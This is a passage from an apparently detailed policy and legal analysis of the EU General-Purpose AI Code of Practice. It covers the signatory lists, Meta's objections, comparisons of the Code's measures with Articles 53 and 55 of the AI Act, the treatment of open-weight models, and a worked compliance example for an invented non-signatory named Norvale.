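The Commission published its first list of signatories on 1 August 2025. Kroet (2025) counted about 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The numbers here exclude xAI because the Commission has always listed it separately, below the full signatories.

| Date of the list | Full signatories | Changes since the previous list |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 26 | |
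| 17 April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA joined; re-inventa appeared and Re-AuditIA disappeared |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta joined; eight names disappeared |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 | None |

The eight signatories that disappeared from the European Commission's list between April and August 2026 were Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. None is a well-known developer of large models, and every major developer that signed in 2025 was still listed in September 2026.

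The Commission gave no reason for the shorter list, but several are possible under its rules. A signatory may withdraw at any time. The Commission lists only signatories that agree to appear, so a company can leave the list and still be a signatory. The Commission also invited "potential future" providers to sign, so some early signatories may never have had a general-purpose model on the market, and officials may have removed them.

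The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, one day after the shorter list was in place. That timing fits either withdrawals or a clean-up of the list. A company with no model to regulate had little reason to stay signed up to commitments that the AI Office would now be checking. The eight departures may have been a single clean-up, but the two lists are fifteen weeks apart, so the companies could also have left one at a time. Either way, the drop from 28 to 21 signatories is poor evidence that developers were losing faith in the Code.

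None of the main Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, is on any of the four lists, though the Act still binds them if they place models on the EU market. Apple and Nvidia, which both develop language models, are missing too. Meta is therefore not quite as alone as reports from the summer of 2025 made it seem, but it stands out for announcing its refusal and defending it in public.

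### Signing under protest

TechInformed, a business technology site, wrote when the first list of signatories came out that most of the biggest AI companies had "bitten the bullet" and signed "despite their misgivings". The Commission had made signing somewhat easier. It promised in its FAQ that the AI Office would not necessarily treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they had not carried them all out straight after signing, since some, such as the cybersecurity measures, might take time. Such companies would count as acting in good faith. They could also withdraw, so a developer with doubts risked little by signing.

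Refusing, by contrast, carried the threat of closer scrutiny, so the signatures show only that the companies preferred signing to refusing. Google may have signed because it thought the Code tolerable or because it thought the scrutiny would be worse, and its post is consistent with both. A company's objections could still be correct, and unanswered by the Commission, even though it signed.

The signatures count against the idea that Meta's objections left it no choice. Google was worried about copyright, trade secrets and slower releases, but signed the whole Code. xAI thought part of the Code was overreach and declined to sign that part. Google did not raise Meta's objection about legal uncertainty, but the letter that Mensch signed asked for the delay partly "to address the uncertainty", and Mistral still signed the Code once the delay had been ruled out.

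One could answer that no other company had all of Meta's problems at once. Mistral publishes weights but has no social network whose posts it wants to train on, and Google has vast amounts of user data but keeps its most capable models closed. Together, these burdens could justify refusing to sign even if neither would alone. This is Meta's best defence, but Meta would need to show which commitments become unworkable for a company with both burdens.

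In July 2026 Meta signed a different voluntary EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, alongside Google, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations*. Meta therefore does not refuse EU codes on principle. The labelling code also helps companies comply with the AI Act, but it covers the Act's rules on AI-generated content rather than Chapter V, which Meta had asked the EU to delete nine months earlier.

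## Does the Code go beyond the AI Act?

In places it does. The Code includes a complaints channel for rightsholders, mandatory outside evaluators, and risk reports that a company sends before anyone requests them, none of which appear in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. Most of the other disputed measures add a date, format or method to a duty that the Act leaves vague. The claim that the Code goes beyond the Act is defensible, but Kaplan's July 2025 statement that it goes "far beyond" is much harder to defend.

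### Seven measures beside the law

The table compares the duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act with measures from the Code's Copyright and Safety & Security chapters.

| Subject | The Act | The Code | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright opt-outs | 53(1)(c): identify and comply with them, including through state-of-the-art technologies | Measure 1.3: follow robots.txt and other accepted machine-readable signals; publish details of web crawlers | Mostly specifies; publishing crawler details is an addition |
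| Infringing outputs | 53(1)(c): have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Measure 1.4: build in technical safeguards and prohibit infringing uses | Disputed |
| Complaints | Nothing | Measure 1.5: name a contact and accept complaints electronically | Adds |
| Outside evaluators | 55(1)(a): evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods | Appendix 3.5: use independent external evaluators too, with two exceptions | Adds |
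| Framework and model reports | 55(1)(b): assess and mitigate systemic risks; 53(1)(a): provide documentation on request | Commitments 1 and 7: write both and send them to the AI Office unprompted | Specifies the work; sending reports unprompted is an addition |
| List of risks | 55(1)(b): "possible systemic risks at Union level" | Appendix 1.4: four named risks that every signatory must analyse | Specifies |
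| Incident deadlines | 55(1)(c): report "without undue delay" | Measure 9.3: report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Specifies |

### Copyright

Because Article 53(1)(c) names opt-outs "in particular", a developer whose crawlers ignored robots.txt would risk breaching the Act whether or not it had signed the Code. Besides robots.txt, Measure 1.3 covers other machine-readable signals only if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are technically workable, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in EU-level discussions. Developers therefore need not look for a signal that a single publisher invented. However, the European Commission notes in the chapter that rightsholders may still opt out in any appropriate manner under copyright law.

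Boniface de Champris, policy manager at the industry group CCIA, said the final provisions on opt-outs and copyright complaints had got worse, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The earlier text partly supports him on opt-outs. The third draft called only for "best efforts" to respect signals other than robots.txt, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft of EU AI Act-Related General-Purpose AI* (2025). The final version makes this a firm commitment, but for a more closely defined set of signals. Signatories also promise to publish information about their crawlers and to let rightsholders receive automatic updates, such as through a web feed. Article 53 has no such requirement, but this is probably one of the least burdensome promises in the Code.

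It is debatable whether the Code's measure on infringing outputs goes beyond the Act. In Meta's favour, the only example in Article 53(1)(c) concerns training material. An infringing output appears later, often in another company's product and at a user's request, and copyright law already settles who is liable. The Article also requires a policy, which is different from building technical safeguards into a model.

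However, the words "in particular" introduce an example and do not limit the duty. EU copyright law can apply to what a model produces as well as to what a developer copies for training, so a policy that ignored outputs would leave out much of the subject. This argument seems right about what the policy must cover but is less convincing about the safeguards, since a developer might prevent infringement in another way, such as by licensing the works. Signatories do have some flexibility, because the safeguards need only be "appropriate and proportionate".

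Measure 1.5, on complaints, clearly goes beyond the AI Act. Signatories must handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is clearly unfounded or repeats an earlier one from the same rightsholder. According to Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code*, the complaints concern breaches of the chapter. The procedure therefore covers commitments that a non-signatory has not made.

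Defenders of the Code's complaints channel can cite Article 56(4), under which the AI Office and the AI Board should aim for codes that take account of all interested parties, including the people affected. That is a good reason to include such a channel in a code, but it does not create a duty under Article 53. Authors have already sued Meta over Llama's training data, so inviting complaints about broken commitments could be a real burden for the company.

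### Safety and security

Independent external evaluation is the best example Kaplan could have given. Article 55(1)(a) requires protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, but does not specify who must carry out the evaluation. Recital 114, in the Act's preamble, mentions independent external testing only as an alternative to internal testing. When the experts proposed external audits in the Code's first draft, The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* noted that the Act did not provide for them. The experts kept the idea in the final text, and the legal scholar Gustavo Gil Gasiola calls it "a controversial provision" in Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

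A defender of the measure would say that a company testing its own model has an interest in finding it safe, and that good evaluation now includes an outside check. This is a good argument for the measure as policy, but it is weaker as a reading of Article 55, because "state of the art" there describes the protocols and tools and gives little indication of who should use them.

Appendix 3.5 allows two exceptions to its requirement for outside evaluation. A signatory can skip it if its model is no riskier than an earlier one that counts as safe. It can also do without an outside evaluator if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

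The framework and model reports involve much more paperwork. In the framework, a signatory defines levels of risk by what a model can do, describes the safeguards each level would need, and estimates when its models will reach the next level. The signatory sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

The model report is due by the time of release, though the AI Office can accept an interim version and give the company up to 15 more business days to submit the rest. The company explains in the report why it considers the risks acceptable, gives all the relevant evaluation results, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It normally sends an update at least every six months for its most capable models.

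Much of this specifies what Article 55(1)(b) already requires, since a company could hardly "assess and mitigate" systemic risks without writing down its methods. Sending the reports unprompted is new, because under Article 53(1)(a) a provider hands over its documentation on request. But Article 56(5) requires the AI Office to aim for regular reports from participants on the measures they have taken and the results, so legislators expected signatories to report more than other providers. The reporting measure is therefore not an example of what Kaplan alleged, which was that the Code contained measures beyond the scope of the AI Act.

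A related provision, Measure 4.2, may matter more to developers. It allows a signatory to proceed with a model only if the signatory has found the systemic risks acceptable. Article 55 of the AI Act requires mitigation but does not explicitly require a company to stop a release if the risk is unacceptable. Under the Code, however, the company sets the criteria and makes the decision itself.

The list of risks has the clearest basis in the Act. Every signatory must analyse four:

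- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- humans losing control of a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs.

Article 56(2) names the type and nature of systemic risks as a subject for codes, so the experts had to cover it. The best objection is that a fixed list settles a legal question that belongs to the Commission. The AI Office had similar doubts and added a note to the second draft suggesting that the points about the meaning of "systemic risk" might fit better in its own guidelines. The list also doesn't let a company conclude that one of the four risks is irrelevant to its model. Still, it is narrower than the Act's definition, which includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. Signatories determine for themselves which of those wider risks their models pose.

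The Code's incident deadlines are easy to justify because the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay" needs a specific time limit. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights law. Article 73 of the Act sets the same two-, ten- and fifteen-day limits for comparable incidents with high-risk AI systems.

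Meta could argue that a complicated case may reasonably need more time, and that requiring companies to report mere suspicions will produce false alarms. The experts anticipated some of this by counting the deadline only from when the company learns of its model's involvement, letting the first report leave out the analysis of causes, and excusing late reports in exceptional circumstances. Meta is also in a weak position to object to precise deadlines, because it complained in its October 2025 submission that the Act's duties lacked detail.

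### What the experts took out, and who wanted more

The third draft had eighteen commitments, and the final Code has twelve. Some of the difference comes from merging and shortening, but several promises disappeared. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, the experts removed:

- a commitment to obtain adequate information about training content that the signatory had not crawled itself;
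- a commitment, for all but small companies, to share best practices in evaluating models and managing systemic risk;
- a commitment to research and introduce stricter security in line with SL4, a demanding level of protection that the research organisation RAND defined.

The final chapter still requires protection against insiders and outside criminals. It describes the outsiders as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. The experts also cut detail about what the risk framework should contain and relied more on general principles, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The law firm suggests that the Commission may hope developers will reach their own consensus.

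These cuts angered people who wanted a stronger Code. Benifei told Andrews that developers had "obtained important concessions" and had no excuse for not upholding the result. He and four other members of the European Parliament objected to the late removal of public transparency measures and to weaker provisions on risk. They also complained that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on the changes. One of them, Axel Voss, wrote that the group thought the Code narrowed the Act's scope and created legal uncertainty. Kaplan also complained of legal uncertainty, but he thought the Code went too far.

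The text supports the complaint about transparency. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Communia (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, makes a similar criticism of the Copyright chapter. Earlier drafts committed companies to being open about their copyright policies, but the final text encourages them to publish a summary.

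The Code can go beyond the AI Act on some points and still fall short of it on others, most clearly on copyright. Article 53(1)(c) of the Act covers all of EU copyright law. Communia's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (March 2025) pointed out that the third draft's commitments dealt mostly with material from crawling the web. The final commitments on lawful access and opt-outs are also limited to crawling. A developer that bought a dataset, or downloaded a collection of pirated books without using a crawler, could keep both commitments and still break copyright law.

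Engadget's description of the chapter as a ban on training with pirated works is therefore too broad. Signing would thus have been somewhat less risky for Meta in the authors' lawsuits than that description suggests, though a signatory must still have a general policy for obeying copyright law.

The experts who wrote the Safety and Security chapter thought it insufficient on its own. In their statement accompanying the European Commission's text, they asked for a dedicated channel for whistleblowers and an AI safety unit of 100 people. They also wanted the Commission to keep the systemic-risk duties focused on the most advanced models, because hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold within a few years. Their position on this point was close to that of Meta, which also considers computing power a poor measure of risk.

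### Open-weight models

The Code became somewhat more favorable to developers of open-weight models after Kaplan complained on their behalf in February 2025. Communia noted improvements for them in the third draft, and the final Safety and Security chapter contains several provisions that suit open-weight models.

Security is the clearest example of the Code being more lenient than the text of the Act. Under Commitment 6, a signatory has to protect a model's parameters against theft only until it publishes them, and the commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download. Article 55(1)(d) requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" and contains neither exception. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that protecting public weights is pointless, and the AI Office would probably agree, but signatories have the exemption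 in writing.

The monitoring rules are flexible too. Measure 3.5 requires "appropriate" monitoring after release, and many of the suggested methods work for a model that runs on other people's computers. A developer can collect feedback, pay people to report faults, and watch software repositories and public forums for signs of misuse. Logging what users type is only one suggestion. However, Meta would have to monitor its model inside its own products, such as its AI assistant.

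Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their models, and publishing the weights is one accepted way of doing so. Publishing the weights may not be enough, because evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, which the developer may have kept private.

The Copyright chapter makes a smaller allowance for developers who use a free and open-source licence. They can warn users about infringing uses in the documentation instead of prohibiting those uses in the licence, but they still need technical safeguards.

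Meta might have benefited from another provision. A model that was on the market before the chapter was published can serve as a "safe reference model" if the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Llama 3.1 405B, released a year earlier, could qualify. Meta could then skip external evaluation for a later model that scored no higher on the relevant tests and posed no materially greater risk, but this would be little help with models meant to outperform their predecessors.

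The difficult requirements apply before release. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to withstand attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning, taking into account how the company distributes the model. Anyone who has the weights can retrain a model to answer questions it used to refuse, so the developer can't rely on refusals. It has to show that the risks are acceptable even if users remove the safeguards, or else keep the weights private, at least at first. Measure 4.2 lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the possible responses to an unacceptable risk, but neither works for copies people have already downloaded.

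This is a real burden, but most of it comes from the Act. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from a model's use as well as its release, and the open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. A non-signatory publishing a powerful model would face the same question about what happens when its safeguards are removed. The Code makes that question explicit but does not prohibit the release of weights. Kaplan's complaint would be stronger if he could show that a capable open-weight model is safe in practice but cannot pass Measure 5.1, and he has not offered an example.

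### Can a voluntary text overreach?

One answer to Meta is that its complaint makes no legal sense, because the Code's publication on 10 July 2025 did not change what the law required of the company. The experts who wrote the Safety and Security chapter described it as specifying "a way of complying" with the Act, which leaves room for others. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act also accept alternative adequate means of compliance. A signatory may promise more than the law requires, but that does not add to anyone else's legal duties.

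The objectives in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fit this view. Under them, following the Code helps a provider demonstrate compliance with the AI Act but is not "conclusive evidence" of it, so departing from one of the Code's commitments should not by itself prove a breach of the Act.

Article 56 also gives the experts some justification for going further than Articles 53 and 55. It requires the AI Office and the AI Board to aim for codes that "cover at least" those obligations, which sets a minimum but no maximum. Meta could reply that codes exist to "contribute to the proper application" of the Act, so each measure needs some connection to a duty in it. This limit is sensible but loose. Outside evaluation clearly helps a company meet its duty to evaluate. A complaints channel helps a company find out whether its copyright policy works,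 which is probably a close enough connection.

The Commission's August 2025 adequacy finding is weaker evidence against Meta's claim. According to CADE, the Commission noted the lack of formal performance indicators but accepted the reporting commitments as adequate for the time being. Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission matched parts of the Code to particular duties in the Act, such as incident reporting to Article 55(1)(c) and cybersecurity to Article 55(1)(d). The Commission was assessing whether the Code did enough. Article 56(6) did not require it to check for excessive demands, so a code with many of them could have passed.

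### The Code as a yardstick

Meta's best reply is that officials will use the voluntary Code to judge all developers, including those that don't sign. The Commission's spokesperson had already called it a benchmark, and the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with it. Gasiola likewise wrote in Verfassungsblog that the Code could become a regulatory benchmark even if some developers stayed out. Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) says the Code's structure suggests that it could inspire binding rules. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as "a minimum standard of practice" that might influence expectations worldwide.

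The signatories' voluntary practice could change how officials interpret a duty that also binds Meta, even if the law stays the same. Article 55 requires evaluation methods that reflect "the state of the art", and what counts as state of the art depends partly on what leading developers do. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral have signed the Safety and Security chapter. If they all define risk levels in advance and add a safety margin, the AI Office can reasonably ask why another developer does neither.

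In December 2025 the Commission consulted on which machine-readable copyright opt-outs developers should respect, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025). The consultation supported both the commitment signatories made in Measure 1.3 of the Code and the duty that Article 53 of the Act places on every provider. A developer that hasn't signed the Code would therefore find it hard to argue that it could ignore a signal on the resulting list.

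Officials can use the Code to judge a non-signatory's compliance only where the Act itself imposes a duty. They can use Measure 9.3 to decide whether a report came "without undue delay", because the Act requires the report, but they cannot use Measure 1.5 to fault a company for having no complaints channel, because the Act does not require one. The Code is therefore most likely to affect Meta through measures that specify the Act's vague duties, where the charge of overreach is weakest. The measures that most clearly add to the Act are the easiest for a non-signatory to ignore.

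Outside evaluation is the addition that should worry Meta most. For now, Meta can point out that Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators. But if every other leading developer uses them, the AI Office may come to regard them as part of state-of-the-art testing. Meta would then have to persuade the Commission, or eventually the Court of Justice, that its internal tests are just as good.

In July 2026, the EU deleted the Commission's power to give a code "general validity", a status that lawyers might have read as making the Code compulsory in practice. The deletion weakened the argument that the Code is not truly voluntary. Non-signatories still face informal pressure to match the Code, but they can contest its use as a benchmark one measure at a time.

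## What a provider that has not signed must do to show compliance

A provider that has not signed the Code has the same duties under the AI Act as a signatory but must show compliance differently. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) require a provider that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The European Commission concentrates on whether signatories are following the Code, while a non-signatory has to explain what it does instead and why that satisfies the Act.

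Whether or not it signs, a provider has the same duties to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, publish the training-content summary, and appoint a representative in the EU, because the Code does not cover these tasks. A provider that has not signed has extra work on technical documentation, copyright and safety.

A developer outside the EU can avoid all of this by keeping its model off the EU market, but it must exclude the EU clearly and unequivocally. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider. The law firm Paul Weiss points out that the Commission has not explained how to word such an exclusion.

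### Estimating compute and notifying the Commission

The work starts before training does. The European Commission expects a company to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run. The company can multiply parameters by tokens, as in the calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, or it can count hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the average share of that peak that the chips reach.

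Take an invented Canadian company, Norvale, which plans to release an open-weight model with 300 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. It will run 16,000 chips for 70 days (about 6.05 million seconds). Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and Norvale expects to reach 40 per cent of that. The hardware method gives

16,000 × (6.05 × 10⁶) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

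and the parameter method gives

6 × (300 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The results are well within the 30 per cent error that the Commission tolerates, and both are far above the threshold of 10²⁵.

Norvale also has to count the compute it uses to generate private synthetic data, including data it throws away. If it generates a trillion tokens with a model of the same size and keeps a tenth of them, it must count the compute for the whole trillion. At two operations per parameter per token, that adds 6 × 10²³ FLOP. This hardly matters to Norvale, but it could push a company just under the threshold over it.

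A company does not have to count computing used for safety evaluations, failed experiments whose results it discards, or the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers. If it distils a small model from a larger "parent" model, by training the small one to imitate the large one, it can also leave out the computing used to train the parent. This last exclusion is generous, because a distilled model can have much of its parent's ability and still stay below the threshold. The Commission could respond by designating such a model individually.

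A company whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep tracking its total compute during and after training. Norvale's estimate is above the threshold, so it has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures, in Norvale's case 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the parameter method with the synthetic data included. It should also describe how the company made the estimate and where it had to approximate.

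Norvale can argue in the notification that its model is not among the most advanced. Since training may not have started, the evidence can be a forecast, such as benchmark scores extrapolated from smaller models. The European Commission strongly advises adding details of the model's architecture, data and training techniques. It then assesses whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, taking into account how far the model exceeds the threshold.

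Norvale's argument would start out weak because its model is at nearly four times the threshold. But the legal test compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and the Commission expects that level to rise. A company that starts training a model of this size in late 2026 therefore has a better argument than it would have had in 2024.

Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must show the company a draft decision and hear its reply. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end on the day it informs the company, but the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. A company that never notifies the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can still designate its model.

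### Documentation, copyright policy and EU representative

Annex XI of the AI Act lists the contents of the technical documentation that a provider keeps for the AI Office. Norvale has to describe:

- the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable-use policy, its licence, and how and when Norvale released it;
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the kinds of input and output;
- how Norvale trained the model, and the reasons for the main design choices;
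- the type and origin of the training data, how Norvale selected it, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and bias;
- the compute, training time and energy that the model took.

Because its model has systemic risk, Norvale must also document its evaluation methods and results, its adversarial testing, any fine-tuning, and how the software components fit together.

Annex XII lists the shorter set of information, which is for companies that build on the model. It includes the technical means to integrate the model, the maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of the training data. A downstream company that thinks a provider is breaking the Act can complain to the AI Office, so giving customers little detail carries some risk.

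Norvale can simplify this part by using the public form in the Code's Transparency chapter. A non-signatory may fill it in without promising anything else in the chapter, such as answering customers within 14 days. A company that objects to the Code on principle may not want to use its form, but there seems to be little practical reason to design another.

The copyright policy has no official form. A provider must document each model separately, but the European Commission accepts a single copyright policy for all of them if the provider applies it for as long as each model is in use.

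A company based outside the EU must also appoint its representative in writing before it releases the model. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the documentation exists and that the provider has met its other duties. It keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the release and answers the AI Office's requests. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. A provider that has not signed the code therefore has to convince its representative that its alternative measures are good enough before it tries to convince the Commission.

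### The training-content summary

Providers have the least flexibility with the training-content summary. The European Commission describes its template as mandatory, including for open-source models, so a provider can't substitute a document of its own design.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides the summary into three parts. In the first, the provider identifies itself and the model, gives the date of its latest data, and describes the languages covered. The provider also gives the amount of each kind of data in broad bands, which for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Apertus (2026), the completed template for version 1.5 of the open-weight model Apertus, gives the actual figure, 17 trillion tokens, as well as the top band.

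The middle part covers the sources of the data, and the level of detail varies a great deal.

| Source | What the provider publishes |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it; a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for what kind of data (text, images and so on) |
| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
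| Web pages collected by or for the provider | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour; the dates; the types of site; a list of the top domains |
| User data | Whether it trained on users' conversations with its AI, or on data from its other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |
| Anything else | A description in words |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its kind used in training. If Norvale took 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, it would have to name every dataset that supplied more than 300 billion. Norvale would have to measure each dataset after filtering, and it could not split one to get below the threshold.

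The list of domains is the most revealing item. A provider ranks the domains it crawled by how much content it took from each, and lists the top 10 per cent. If Norvale crawled five million domains, its list would have 500,000 entries, which it could publish as a separate file. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission also recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used an unlisted domain.

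Meta's complaint that the template exposes commercially sensitive information is strongest here, since a competitor could learn a good deal from a ranked list of half a million domains. On most other points, the Commission lets companies withhold details such as the proportions of their data sources, the individual works they used, and whom they licensed data from.

In the last part of the summary, the provider describes how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. It also has to tick a box to show whether it has signed the Code, so a non-signatory discloses its status each time it publishes a summary. Signatories have to describe their opt-out measures too.

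The provider must publish the summary when the model reaches the EU market, both on its own website and wherever else it distributes the model. If it trains the model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The AI Office may check whether the provider has completed the template correctly, but it does not check whether particular works were in the training data.

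### Designing safety measures without the Code

A non-signatory has to design its own process for assessing and reducing systemic risk, but it can start from a published example. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sets out what such a process might look like for an imaginary developer. METR took most of it from the Code and marked which passages come from the Code or the Act, which from a Californian law, and which from none of these. A non-signatory can use those marks to see the source of any passage it would leave out.

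In METR's example, the developer runs quick tests each time effective training compute doubles, and again before it gives the model new tools or opens it to new teams. It does a full assessment before release. For its most capable models, it repeats the assessment at least every six months, unless the model and the ways people can use it have not changed since the last report. METR warns that the example may not comply fully with the Code and says it does not consider the example state of the art.

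An open-weight developer could not copy all of it. In an August 2025 version, a model reaches the threshold for cyberattacks if it has a 50% chance of solving problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. Before offering such a model to outsiders, the developer checks the identity of anyone who wants its advanced hacking abilities. Norvale can't check who downloads its weights, so it would have to keep dangerous abilities out of the model, delay publishing the weights, or show that the abilities add little to what attackers already have.

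### Reporting the measures and comparing them with the Code

Once it has chosen its measures, a non-signatory has to report them to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission has set no format or deadline for this report, but it expects providers of systemic-risk models to report proactively, whether or not they follow the Code. The Act itself requires documentation only on request, so a company could wait to be asked, but it would be ignoring the Commission's stated expectation.

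Contacting the European Commission early can also help the company. Since August 2025, the Commission has held technical discussions with providers about how they assess and reduce systemic risk. It also promised in its guidelines to give particular consideration to companies that had no systemic-risk model on the market before then, which would include Norvale.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected companies to have checked whether their models were covered, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. He says it also expected them to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". That wording is his, and it doesn't quite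 match the legal test, because a non-signatory has to comply with the Act, not the Code's chapters.

The Commission's guidelines give a gap analysis as one example of how a provider can explain its alternative measures. Paul Weiss goes further and tells clients that non-signatories "should" carry one out. The Commission has named no other method, though, and a company that refused to do a gap analysis would probably have to answer the same questions later.

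To carry one out, Norvale would go through the Code measure by measure and find the duty in the Act that each one serves. Where it already does the same thing, it records that and moves on. Where the Act contains no matching duty, as with the complaints channel for rightsholders, it can say so. The remaining measures need an argument, with evidence attached. Four of Norvale's might look like this:

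| The Code's measure | Norvale's measure | Difference | Argument that the Act is still met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outside evaluators test the model (Appendix 3.5) | A separate in-house team tests it before release; outside researchers test the published weights | No outsider tests the model before release | Article 55(1)(a) requires state-of-the-art methods but does not specify who applies them; Annex XI refers to "internal and/or external" adversarial testing |
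| Updated model report at least every six months for the most capable models (Commitment 7) | An update every year, or sooner if monitoring reveals a new danger | Up to six months longer between updates | Article 55(1)(b) sets no interval, and published weights do not change |
| Four separate responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (Measure 8.1) | The board oversees risk; one safety director owns and monitors it; an outside auditor checks the work each year | The same person owns and monitors the risk | Article 55 does not prescribe job roles, and the audit supplies an independent check |
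| Incident reports within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm (Measure 9.3) | A report within 10 days for every incident | Slower for disrupted infrastructure and cybersecurity breaches; faster for some other harms | Article 55(1)(c) requires reports "without undue delay" and sets no number of days |

The argument about job roles is probably the strongest of these. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of Commitment 8, interprets the measure partly through proportionality, the principle that a legal burden should not exceed what its purpose requires. A fairly small company can use that principle to defend a simpler structure. But the study also links the Code's arrangement to best practice in other safety-critical industries, so the AI Office could ask why Norvale needs to depart from it.

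The text of the Act gives good support to the case for in-house testing, but open weights weaken that case in practice. If outside researchers find a serious danger a week after release, the model can no longer be recalled. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could rely on in-house testing more safely. Norvale would do better to give a few outsiders access before it publishes the weights.

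Unchanged weights are not enough to justify Norvale's yearly updates, because other people can fine-tune the model or connect it to new tools, and either can make it more dangerous. Norvale would also need to show that its monitoring detects such changes quickly.

The row on incidents is the weakest. Ten days is a long time to wait before reporting a failing power grid, and the Act's own limit for high-risk AI systems is two days. Norvale gains almost nothing from its single deadline, so it should adopt the Code's deadlines. A gap analysis also helps the company see where following the Code is easier than defending a different approach.

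Norvale's biggest problem is that users can strip the safeguards from a published model. This problem is not in the table because the Act and the Code both require Norvale to deal with it, so there is no gap to explain.

The company should keep every version of the analysis. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, October 2026) describes draft rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. If the Commission adopts them, Norvale could have to defend a 2026 choice in the 2030s.

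### What could replace the Code as a benchmark

A harmonised standard would protect a provider better than either the Code or a gap analysis, because it comes with a presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains that under this presumption, the authorities have to prove that a provider broke the law. Currently, a non-signatory has to prove that it complied.

The European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* requires the Commission's requests to the standards bodies to include the duties for general-purpose models in Chapter V. But the work under way in 2026 covers only high-risk AI systems, in areas such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reported that the Commission was putting off standards for general-purpose models to test the Code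 first.

Even the standards for high-risk systems are late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026. The two European standards bodies adopted one of the standards, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council acknowledged in their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

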